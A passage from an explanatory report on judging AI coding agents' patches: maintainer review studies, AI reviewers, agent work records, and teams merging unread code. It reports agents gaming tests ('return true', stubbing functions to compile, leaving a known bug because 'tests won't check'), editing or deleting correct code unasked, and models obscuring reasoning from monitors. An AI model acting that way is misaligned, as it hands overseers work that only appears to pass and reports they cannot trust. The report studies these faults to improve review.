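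The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches that their projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these patches about 90% of the way to something they would merge, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. METR divides every model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

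After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. So they accepted about 39% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR summarizes this as roughly half of the passing patches falling short even after the adjustment.

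The baseline acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and the study's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even at 54%, the maintainers would have accepted agents' patches only about three quarters as often as human ones. The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer has stricter standards.

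### Wrong behavior and poor code

The maintainers sorted most of their rejections under three reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code itself was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught most faults of the first two kinds, but tests of behavior can't catch poor code quality.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

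- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue.
- Claude 4 Opus passed review only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet. On many tasks, though, it went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

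Later Claude models lost fewer patches to failed tests and more to objections about problems that tests of behavior don't catch, until 4.5 Sonnet reduced those objections too. Higher pass rates don't automatically bring better code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, cites an analysis of 4,442 Java assignments that found no direct correlation between passing the tests and the code's overall quality and security.

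In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of Azul, a Java company, says that objections to style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. He also suspects that some of the rejections indicate missing tests. The baseline partly answers the first point, because the same maintainers applied the same opinions to the human patches and accepted far more of them. But they may have recognized AI-written code by its style and judged it more harshly, and METR doesn't claim that the blinding was perfect.

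### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had one attempt at each task, while a human contributor would normally read the reviewer's comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

The experiment favored the agents in other ways. The researchers removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request, though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. The issues were old, and a maintainer might have remembered the fix the project had merged.

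METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The side check covered 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audits found far more false rejections, but they covered tasks that models had struggled with or a different benchmark.

Between mid-2024 and September 2025, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. The evidence for this difference is weak. Its standard error is 5.5 points, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that even a tenfold gap would soon close because AI capabilities double every three to six months.

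### Patches from newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses a "blocker" condition scores zero, while other conditions, such as readability, only raise or lower the score. Tests, automatic checks and a language model grade the patches, so no maintainer reads them.

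Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score in June 2026, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores can't show whether METR's gap has closed, because the conditions cover wrong behavior as well as poor code, and the benchmark has no baseline of blind-reviewed human patches.

One of its tasks does show the kind of fault that maintainers object to. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the error output, and use it throughout a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had classed this fault as a blocker.

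*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a November 2026 benchmark, applies similar rules to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. About one run in ten lost credit under these rules. The strongest models lost the most, presumably because more of their patches worked and so had credit to lose.

Maintainers' accounts are more favorable than the benchmark scores. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI had some part in 80% of the pull requests to his terminal emulator library. The early AI fixes he saw treated symptoms and showed no understanding of the program. He writes that fixes over the past year have landed "in the right ballpark", although many agents still take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the rest of the library.

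He is one maintainer writing from memory, and the patches he receives, unlike METR's, have already been filtered. Somebody ran into the bug, worked with an agent until the fix helped, and thought it worth sending. He also expects to improve a first version, which METR's yes-or-no verdicts didn't allow for.

Counting merges in public projects can't show whether patches have improved. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found that model upgrades that raised benchmark scores by 5 to 18 points did not increase merging. But pull requests were almost always merged by their own authors, so a merge showed only that a developer considered the work finished.

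### Intent, fit and upkeep

A reader of the diff can ask whether the change is what the project wanted, including where neither the issue nor the tests settle the question, as with the empty list in `paginate`. The reader can also ask whether the change fits the surrounding code, as with the `ceil_div` helper, and how much work it will take to maintain, as with `LOG_WARNING`. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after merging, argues that the maintenance burden is the decisive measure of a coding agent, and that projects should protect review instead of trying to speed it up.

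Reading a patch also matters when tests could check a property but usually don't. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Only one in nine included a test of speed or another performance property, and most of the tests that maintainers merged also passed on the slow version. Maintainers were more likely to accept small fixes that removed code than large additions, though the study didn't test whether making a fix smaller would make it more likely to be accepted.

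### Edits the task didn't need

A patch that changes more than it has to takes longer to read and has more places for a mistake. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measured unneeded changes in 7,660 patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. All the patches had passed their benchmark's tests. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They split each patch into blocks of neighboring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

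On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Most of the extra edits were welcome or harmless, since 61% were in test files and 13% were in documentation. Outside test files, the agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines as the developers. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' patches.

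A block that the tests don't need may still matter. Suppose a patch to `paginate` adds these lines before the formula:

```python
if total == 0:
    return 1
```

Both of the project's tests pass without them, but the search screen needs them. Goel and colleagues therefore used a stricter check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behavior in the same way as the developers' patch. By this check, agents left 4.5 percentage points more unneeded code than developers. But the check favors developers almost by definition, so the study can't show which group over-edits more.

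Reviewers can't skip the unneeded code in a patch. When researchers ran the programs with and without the unneeded blocks, 89% of the blocks changed behavior, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. Hardly any were leftover debugging code. Most were in the agent's first attempt at a fix, so cleaning up scratch work wouldn't remove them.

Automatic cleanup can remove code that a patch needs. When the researchers asked the models to justify every part of their own patches and drop what they couldn't justify, the models found about a third of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches. A second method removed every block that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests required. It caught two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task.

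A receiver can instead ask for less code. The choice of model also affects how much there is to read. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of tasks, but the Gemini model left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks per task.

### What AI reviewers catch and wrongly flag

De Icaza runs two AI reviews on every contribution before he reads it line by line, and reports that they find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. But Shen and colleagues' AI reviewers accepted more than half of the wrong patches they read.

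Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested what agents can find by reading code without compiling it or running tests. She took 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects and planted 31 defects in 25 of them. Most of the defects broke a project's own rules, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain code. Three Claude models reviewed each pull request five times, with instructions to fix any problems it introduced.

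| Kind of defect | Runs repaired, agent alone | Runs repaired, with a rule checker |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code itself, such as a call to a function that no longer exists | 44 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Breaks a project convention | 52 of 120 | 118 of 120 |
| Breaks a rule about structure or a required test | 37 of 135 | 121 of 135 |
| Several defects | 17 of 75 | 70 of 75 |

Working alone, the agents almost always fixed mistakes that anyone could see from the code, but usually missed violations of rules that the code doesn't state. The last column shows the results when a commercial checker with each project's rules showed the agents where the problems were. Wynter works for the company that sells the checker, and the company had configured it with the same types of rule whose violations she planted. Some of the repairs in both columns failed to compile or removed the new behavior. Even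 so, the contrast between the first row and the others shows how much a general reviewer misses by not knowing the rules.

The agents also edited correct code. On the five pull requests without defects, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 16 of 25 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other 5 runs, Fable deleted the new feature. When GitHub Copilot's code review was added, Haiku and Sonnet each edited correct code in response to its comments in 12 of 15 runs, and they didn't repair significantly more of the real defects than without it.

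Wynter suggests that an instruction to fix any problems implies that there are some. Shen and colleagues' AI reviewers, which only had to accept or reject each patch, rarely rejected a correct one. So whoever receives a patch can limit the damage by asking an AI reviewer for a verdict with reasons instead of letting it edit the patch.

A short list of findings can also make an agent less careful. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken and the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, though it fixed all four in every run without the checker.

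Before relying on an AI reviewer, a receiver should try it on patches whose quality is already known. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) reports an experiment that used several AI code reviewers in succession. Only the reviewer that scored highest on known cases could separate patches that failed the tests from patches that passed.

### What human reviewers miss

The earlier calculation of when reading a patch is worthwhile used a guess that a reader catches half of the errors. METR's study can't provide a measured rate, because nobody independently established which of the accepted patches were wrong. It does show that human verdicts vary. The projects had originally accepted all 47 reference patches, but about 15 failed a second review. In each case, the first reviewer had missed something, the second asked for too much, or the project's standards had changed between the reviews.

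Human readers also miss wrong behavior, as the SciPy regression and the mislabelled repair-tool patches showed, but those studies don't report how often this happens. All of these faults showed up when somebody ran the code on a suitable input, so a maintainer with an hour for a patch may do better to start with a comparison of its outputs and then read the diff for fit and maintainability.

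## Reviewing how the agent reached its patch

After comparing outputs and reading the diff, a maintainer can also look at the agent's record of its work. It may show which files the agent read, which fixes it tried and dropped, and what it tested. But users only run the patch, so it isn't obvious that the record should affect the decision to merge.

### Why the record might not matter

Whether a patch is correct depends only on the code. If one agent arrives at `(total + size - 1) // size` by analyzing the bug and another arrives at it after forty random edits, the two patches give the same page count for every input, so it would make no sense to merge one and reject the other. A maintainer should likewise reject a wrong patch no matter how carefully the agent worked.

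The argument holds whenever somebody has established what the code does. The proof for the formula covers every positive total and page size, and nothing in the agent's log could invalidate it. Most patches have no proof, however, so the receiver has seen right answers on some inputs and has to estimate how the patch behaves on the others. How the agent found the patch is evidence for that estimate, even though it has no effect on the code.

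Suppose two agents fix `paginate`. The first runs the function on lists of several lengths, notices that the extra page appears whenever the page size divides the total, rewrites the formula, and tries page sizes that neither test uses. The second deletes the `+ 1` and sees the test with eleven items fail. It puts the `+ 1` back, adds a branch for exactly ten items, changes the branch to cover multiples of 5, and stops when both tests pass.

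Both patches pass the same two tests, but the passes aren't equally informative. The careful agent used the tests to check an explanation it already had, while the guessing agent used them to choose among edits and would have stopped at any edit that worked for those two inputs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) says that it is generally hard to separate the checks that shaped a coding agent's patch from an independent assessment of it, because agents run tests and react to the results while they work.

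A reader would spot the stray 5 in this diff but could easily miss an equivalent mistake in a patch of several hundred lines. The record can help a receiver decide which patches to read closely. Suppose that the agent traced the cause for 75 of every 100 passing patches and guessed for the other 25, and that 5% of the traced patches and 45% of the guesses are wrong. Overall, 15% are wrong, as in the earlier example of the small internal tool, where reading a patch took 20 minutes and saved 9 on average. Reading a guessed patch would save 27 minutes on average, and reading one of the others would save 3, so a receiver who could tell them apart would read only the guesses.

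These percentages are invented. The benefit depends on how well reviewers can use the record to tell good patches from bad ones, and on how long that takes.

### AI reviewers with and without the record

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how many problems AI reviewers find with and without the record of the agent's work. Eight of the ten researchers work for Microsoft or GitHub, and GitHub makes one of the two review tools in the study.

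They needed patches, records of how the agent wrote them, and a list of known problems in each patch. The public projects they looked at that had agent records had few human review comments, so they had a model write the comments. To test this method, they took 100 human-written pull requests that the contributor had revised once before merging. GPT-5.5 saw the request and both versions, but not the reviewers' comments, and explained what was wrong with the earlier version. Its comments covered 81% of the 126 comments from human reviewers.

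The researchers then collected patches and records from three coding set-ups (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) on the 113 DeepSWE tasks, which gave 339 patches. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each patch with the task's reference patch and wrote 882 comments on what was wrong, which served as the reference comments.

Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every patch without seeing the reference patch or the comments, once in OpenAI's Codex and once in GitHub Copilot. It could always read the patch and the repository. The table gives recall, the share of reference comments that the reviewer's comments matched, averaged over the six combinations of coding set-up and review tool. The last column covers only the 51 comments that explain why a patch failed its task's tests.

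| What the reviewer had besides the code | Recall, all comments | Recall, failure-related comments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (diff only) | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| The full record | 25.87% | not reported |
| Messages only, without commands and outputs | 29.03% | 30.81% |
| The full record, after first picking out useful parts | 27.83% | 31.65% |
| The full record, consulted after reading the code | 27.08% | 32.49% |
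| A structured map of the record | 30.35% | 40.40% |

Simply giving reviewers the full record helped in four of the six combinations. Recall fell slightly in the other two, where GPT-5.6 Sol had written the patches. Reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the record's text, so they may have missed the useful parts.

The reviewer makes the map by reading the record before looking at the code and turning it into a short list of questions, typically eight. Each question cites the event that prompted it and gives a place in the code, an input that might fail and a quick way to check. The reviewer may run up to ten checks, and also reads through the code separately in case the record points to nothing useful.

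### From an agent's assumption to a bug

One task concerned cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. For example, it can turn a dictionary holding the text "1" into an `Inner` object whose field `x` is the number 1. Developers can override a conversion by registering a hook, a function of their own that cattrs calls instead.

An agent using GPT-5.5 was asked to add a new kind of conversion that keeps the valid fields when others can't be converted. It wrote a separate code path for this and said in one message that the new path could still pass each field to the registered hooks, which would preserve developers' custom behavior.

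The reviewer treated that sentence as something to check. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns 999, then converted the same data in both ways:

```python
converter.register_structure_hook(Inner, lambda value, _: Inner(999))

converter.structure({"x": "1"}, Inner)                 # Inner(999)
converter.partial_structure({"x": "1"}, Inner).value   # Inner(1)
```

The existing method calls the hook, and the new one ignores it. `Inner(1)` looks like a correct conversion, so a test that checked only ordinary data would pass. The agent believed the patch was correct, so its message didn't point out the bug. But the reviewer learned from the message which behavior the patch relied on, and running the code exposed the bug.

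Command outputs can also show reviewers what to check. FastAPI, a library for building web services, groups addresses into routers, which can contain other routers. An agent had to add an on/off setting for automatic replies to one kind of web request. If an inner router leaves the setting blank, the outer router's setting should apply. A test of which setting takes precedence failed, the agent fixed the code, and all 11 tests it then ran passed.

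Because of this history, the map included a question about whether the repair also worked for nested routers. The reviewer left the setting blank on the inner routers and switched it on for the outer router, and the application refused the request. When the patch copied the inner routers' addresses, it stored a blank setting as "off", so the outer router's setting no longer had an effect.

### How much of the gain comes from the record?

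The reviewers who had only the diff didn't see the task description, which the other reviewers got because the record begins with the user's request. Some of the advantage of having the record may therefore come from knowing what the patch was supposed to do. Someone receiving a patch normally has the issue, so the useful comparison would give both groups the diff and the issue, and only one group the record. The study didn't make that comparison.

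Luo and colleagues report that 98.7% of the questions in the maps cite events other than the request, so the reviewers used the rest of the record. That doesn't show how many of the extra problems they would have found from the request alone. Comparing the methods that use the record gives better evidence, because all of those reviewers had access to the request. On average, the map outperformed simple access to the full record by about 4.5 percentage points.

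The gain on failure-related problems is the most striking result, but it comes from few cases. The rise from 22.90% to 40.40% of 51 comments is roughly nine comments. Reviewing each patch twice makes the estimate steadier but doesn't add new problems to find.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the reference comments, reviewed the patches and decided which comments matched. Problems the model tends to overlook could be missing from both the reference list and every review, so the true share of problems found may well be lower than these figures. This bias applies to all the methods, so it affects the comparison between them less. The reference comments also depend on comparison with a reference patch, and a patch can differ from the reference and still be right.

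Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every line would have high recall. Luo and colleagues didn't report how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, arguing that a comment missing from the reference list may still be valid. Reviewers with the map did cover more reference comments without writing many more of their own. Across the six combinations, they wrote 1,994 comments and covered 574 reference comments, while diff-only reviewers wrote 1,945 and covered 428. With or without the map, most of the comments may not match anything on the list, and someone on a real project would have to check them.

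Guo and colleagues, whose reviewer models were older or smaller than the agent, did measure false alarms. On 32 Django runs, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches from the diff alone and rejected almost none of the acceptable ones. When the researchers added an organized but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and the work that might be missing, it caught 91% of the defective patches but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones. The full, unorganized record didn't give the best balance of catches and false alarms for any of the six reviewers.

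GPT-4.1 is much older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its false alarms may overstate the problem for current reviewers. But GPT-4.1 also had to decide from what it read, while the reviewer in the cattrs example ran the code before reporting a bug. A receiver can likewise write a test for any suspicion that comes from a record, and drop the suspicion if the patch gives the right answer.

The median review with the map cost $1.13 to $2.06, depending on the combination, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. Giving the reviewer only the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60 and achieved most of the gain in overall recall. When Codex reviewed GPT-5.5's patches, the review with the map matched 58 reference comments that the diff-only review missed, but missed 28 that the diff-only review matched. Running both would have covered 157 of the 355 reference comments, compared with 129 for the map alone.

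### Passing runs that look lucky

If a messy record is a sign of a bad patch, messy runs that pass should be worth finding. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 passing runs by the OpenHands agent, using eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and called 122 of them (10.7%) "lucky passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

Their software scores a run as follows:

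1. It labels each step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping.
2. It merges other passing runs on the same task, normally five, into a map of known routes to a solution.
3. It gives the run up to 100 points. Up to 65 depend on how closely the run follows those routes, 25 on whether it moves forward instead of backtracking or blindly repeating an action, and 10 are for passing the tests.
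4. It calls a passing run lucky if it scores below 47 and ideal if it scores 70 or more.

Most of the score therefore measures resemblance to other successful runs. An agent that finds an unusual but sound solution can lose many points, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. They classify 15 of the 122 lucky runs as valid solutions reached by a different route. Without those 15, the share of lucky runs is 9.4%.

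They sort the others into four groups. In 42 runs, the agent kept retrying until something worked. In 41, the software classified the implementation as incomplete and the tests as too weak to detect this. In 19, the agent made a quick edit and never checked it, and in 5 it explored for a long time without focus.

None of this shows that the lucky patches are wrong. The paper calls them correct, meaning that they pass the benchmark's tests, and the researchers didn't run stricter tests on them. Only the group with incomplete implementations, 3.6% of the passing runs, suggests wrong patches. The software assigned runs to that group by comparing their steps with those of other runs, not by finding an input on which the patch fails. The 10.7% figure therefore can't be added to, or compared with, the rates of wrong patches in earlier sections.

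One task, from the Python library requests, shows that a run's score may have little to do with the code it produces. GPT-4o found the faulty call, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed its diff, and its run scored 88. Claude Opus 4.6 made a targeted edit and stopped after four steps without checking it, and its run scored 33. If the two edits were equivalent, the patches are equally good.

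Another passing run on the same task raises doubts about the data. According to the paper, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the source file. Unless something else changed, the program should still have failed the test, so either the software missed an edit or the test result was unreliable.

A closely related version of the score ranks a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing one about 77% of the time. So the process helps predict whether a patch passes the tests, but a receiver already knows whether it does. Sahoo and colleagues say that their software shouldn't approve patches automatically, and a project couldn't easily use it anyway, since it needs several other passing runs on the same task.

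A simpler check is whether the agent ran any relevant test after its last edit. Of the 122 lucky runs, 57 contained no verification step. A receiver who finds no such step can run the tests, which takes less time than scoring the whole record.

### Wrong patches and the beliefs behind them

An agent can also follow an orderly routine and still be wrong about the program. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in the reasoning that models write for themselves before each action. They tested four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, for 400 runs in total. The researchers could read the reasoning in full because all four models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

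GPT-5.6 Luna extracted every statement about the task that someone could check against the original code, the task description or library documentation. It found 76,537, about 191 per run. An AI agent then looked for evidence for and against each one. After correcting for the agent's own errors, the researchers estimate that at least 9.6% of the statements were false. The models were wrong in 5.5% of statements about the requirements and 13.5% of those about how the existing code behaves.

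False statements were a poor warning sign, because 96.7% of the runs that passed the benchmark's tests also contained at least one. Often the agent discovered its mistake later, or the patch didn't depend on it.

The researchers therefore started from the 188 patches that failed and worked backward. For each patch, they wrote a correction that made it pass, then read the agent's reasoning for false statements that could explain the defects. They found at least one such statement for 127 of the 188 patches (67.6%). Only about one in 26 of the false statements in the failed runs could explain a defect.

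In one case, a model had to reserve certain tags for privileged users in NodeBB, a forum program. It considered whether capital letters should matter, wrote "Probably exact", and compared tags exactly. But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before saving it, so an ordinary user could type `LOCKED` and create the reserved tag `locked`. The tests didn't cover this. A reviewer would have to read the model's reasoning to see that it had guessed, because the diff shows only an ordinary comparison.

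To check that the beliefs had caused the defects, the researchers returned to the point just before the agent submitted its patch and sent a message correcting the false statement. In 162 of 182 such trials (89.0%), the agent then fixed the related defect, usually by changing a few lines. The correction made the whole patch pass in only 21 trials (11.5%), because other defects remained or the tests didn't cover the one the agent had fixed.

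Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the false statements caused the defects, but the trial doesn't quite establish that. Telling an agent that NodeBB lowercases its tags also tells it where to look for a bug, so it would probably fix the comparison even if it had never considered whether tags are lowercased. The trials do show that a short, accurate correction is often enough to get a particular defect fixed, which is useful to a receiver who has found one.

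The researchers also knew that each patch had failed and had already worked out how to repair it, so they knew which of about 25 false statements per run to look for. A receiver doesn't have this information but can narrow the search by checking only what the final patch relies on, starting with statements that the agent hedged and never tested.

A few statements are warnings in themselves. In a task for qutebrowser, a web browser, a model had to supply a missing JavaScript function for arrays. Its version also appeared as an extra item when a web page looped over an array in a common way. The model left this unfixed because "tests won't check". The tests did not catch the problem, and the patch passed.

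### What only the record shows

The record can contain facts that neither testing nor reading the diff would uncover. For example, a fix that the agent copied from a published solution looks like any other good fix in a diff and may pass every test, including held-out ones, but the record may contain the command that downloaded it. The fix may be correct, but the original author may have attached licence terms that affect the receiver.

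If the fix came from the model's training data, there is no download to find. The only trace may be in the model's reasoning, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the Django version that introduced the `edit_only` option.

The record can also help a receiver in these ways:

- **Counting attempts.** The diff doesn't show how many attempts the agent needed, which, as calculated earlier, affects the chance that a passing patch is wrong.
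- **Recovering abandoned versions.** *Termination Lag* (2026) found that in 1–8% of runs that reached a patch passing the benchmark's tests, the agent went on working and ended with a patch that failed. A receiver with the record could recover the earlier version.
- **Seeing which checks really ran.** In the Django case from Guo and colleagues' study, only the record showed that the agent's own test had never run.
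- **Finding actions outside the patch.** An agent may have installed a package, changed a setting on the machine or sent data to an outside service. None of these need appear in the diff.

### When the record is missing, misleading or too long

Companies that sell access to models often withhold the reasoning or provide only a summary, which is why Wang and colleagues studied open-weight models. People using a commercial agent may therefore be unable to search its reasoning for a remark like "tests won't check". The agent's messages and commands are usually available, though, and reviewers in the study by Luo and colleagues benefited from messages alone. But the messages are likely to leave out doubts that the agent never resolved.

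Even complete reasoning may not match what drove the change. A model can give a tidy justification for an edit it would have made anyway, or do something different from what it described. For 61 of the 188 failing patches, no false statement explained the defects. In one of those runs, the model wrote a patch file by hand and miscounted its lines, which cut off the end of a new source file. In another, it correctly listed a function among those to move to a new file, but deleted it from the old file without adding it to the new one.

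In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that the model's reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing. Training may make this worse. Guo and colleagues cite research suggesting that models can learn to obscure their reasoning when training rewards them for satisfying a monitor that reads it.

A receiver should therefore trust the code over the agent's account when the two conflict. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) builds this rule into an automatic check. Its system infers what problem the patch solves from the patch and the rest of the record, without seeing the issue. If a stated intention conflicts with the finished change, the system follows the change. For the multiples-of-5 patch, it should conclude that the problem was an extra page on lists whose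 length is a multiple of 5, even if the agent wrote in its notes that it would fix every page size. Comparing that conclusion with the issue would reveal the mistake.

The length of these records is a more ordinary obstacle. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied averaged 70 steps, with about 25,000 tokens of reasoning, or very roughly 18,000 words. The failing patches typically changed about 100 lines. Few maintainers will read that much to judge a patch of that size, and the AI reviewers that could open the full record didn't read most of it either. Records can also contain passwords or private files that the agent came across, so a contributor may have good reason not to share one. Luo and colleagues recommend scanning records for secrets before sharing them.

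Command outputs are the hardest part of a record for an agent to get wrong, because tools produce them. A receiver can rerun the commands and compare the results. But an accurate output can still mislead someone who doesn't check which inputs it covers. In the FastAPI run, all 11 tests passed, but none of them left the setting blank on two nested routers while switching it on outside them.

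## Merging patches that no person has read

Some teams no longer read the diff and merge whatever passes their automated checks. The most detailed public accounts come from the companies doing this, and they cover the method far more thoroughly than its failures.

### Why a team might stop reading

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In five months, Codex produced about a million lines of code through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team started with three engineers, each of whom would have had to read about 3,000 lines every working day to read all the code once in that time.

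The better argument for merging unread code is that an hour of a person's time can do more good spent on automatic checks than on review. A review comment corrects one patch, but an automatic check based on that comment applies to every later patch. Lopopolo's team turned review comments and user-reported bugs into such checks. Automatic checks miss faults, but so do human reviewers, as the SciPy regression showed. Volume alone doesn't justify merging unread code, since the team could produce less of it.

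Lopopolo adds that when agents work much faster than people can pay attention, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with few patches. Under the cost rule from earlier, this means that a wrong merge does little harm. That may be true of a product used mostly by coworkers, but it isn't true of login code.

### StrongDM's scenarios

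StrongDM, a security software company, takes the most extreme position. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, gives two rules: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". His three-person team started in July 2025. Its agents soon wrote `return true` to get past narrow tests, and the team realized that an agent could also rewrite any test stored with the code. Three things took the place of reading:

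- **Scenarios.** These describe what a user does from start to finish. The team often keeps them outside the codebase, like the held-out tests described earlier.
- **A satisfaction score.** This is the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, and a language model can do the judging.
- **Clones of outside services.** The team built imitations of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google products. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them and rehearse failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

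Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, saw a demonstration of the system, so there is outside evidence that it exists. But McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, count of faults that reached users, or comparison with code that people had reviewed. He also gives no evidence for his claim that agents' long runs now "compound correctness".

A good score could also hide serious faults. An average of 98% might mean that every scenario fails occasionally, or that one scenario in fifty always fails, and that scenario might be the one that tests whether a dismissed employee loses access. The clones can hide faults too. If the agents misunderstand how Okta reports an expired login, the clone and the product may both contain the mistake, and every scenario will pass.

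Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* raises the legal objection that responsibility for a failure is hard to trace because no person reviewed the code, wrote the test that validated it or built the replica it ran against. StrongDM says people define the scenarios and constraints. If so, someone decided what to check, even though nobody looked at the code.

### OpenAI's agent reviewers

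On Lopopolo's team, people may review pull requests but don't have to. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until they all approve. It can also start the application, operate it through a browser and search its logs, so it can reproduce a bug and record a video of the fix. Automatic checks enforce structural rules, such as which layers of the program may depend on which others.

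When no person reads a patch, little can block its merge. If a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it. This saves time when the test is unreliable, but a timing bug in the patch can also cause intermittent failures, and rerunning the test until it passes lets the bug through.

The method also let the code deteriorate. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote their preferences down as rules, such as using shared helper functions instead of writing new ones. Background agents now look for violations and submit small cleanup patches, most of which a person can review in under a minute. An agent checking the helper-function rule would catch the `paginate` patch that ignores `ceil_div`.

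The team counted 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. It estimated that the work took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken. Lopopolo gives no defect rate, and he says the team doesn't know whether the program's structure will stay coherent over years.

### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, is a much harder case than a new internal tool because it has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its founder, Sumner (2026), describes using agents to translate all 535,496 lines of it from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash or leak memory. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude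 Fable 5.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They

1. wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, which Sumner read,
2. translated 1,448 files one by one,
3. fixed about 16,000 compiler errors,
4. fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others, working separately, tried to show that it was wrong. The agents still replaced some troublesome functions with empty ones to get the code to compile, and they wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

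The patch added just over a million lines. Sumner read many of them beside the original Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, but nobody could read all of it in 11 days. For the rest he relied mainly on the reviewing agents and the test suite. On Linux the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against both versions. Sumner reports that none were skipped or deleted, and he confirmed that they were running.

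A full pass covered only the behavior that the tests checked, and by July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed. One came from a line like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

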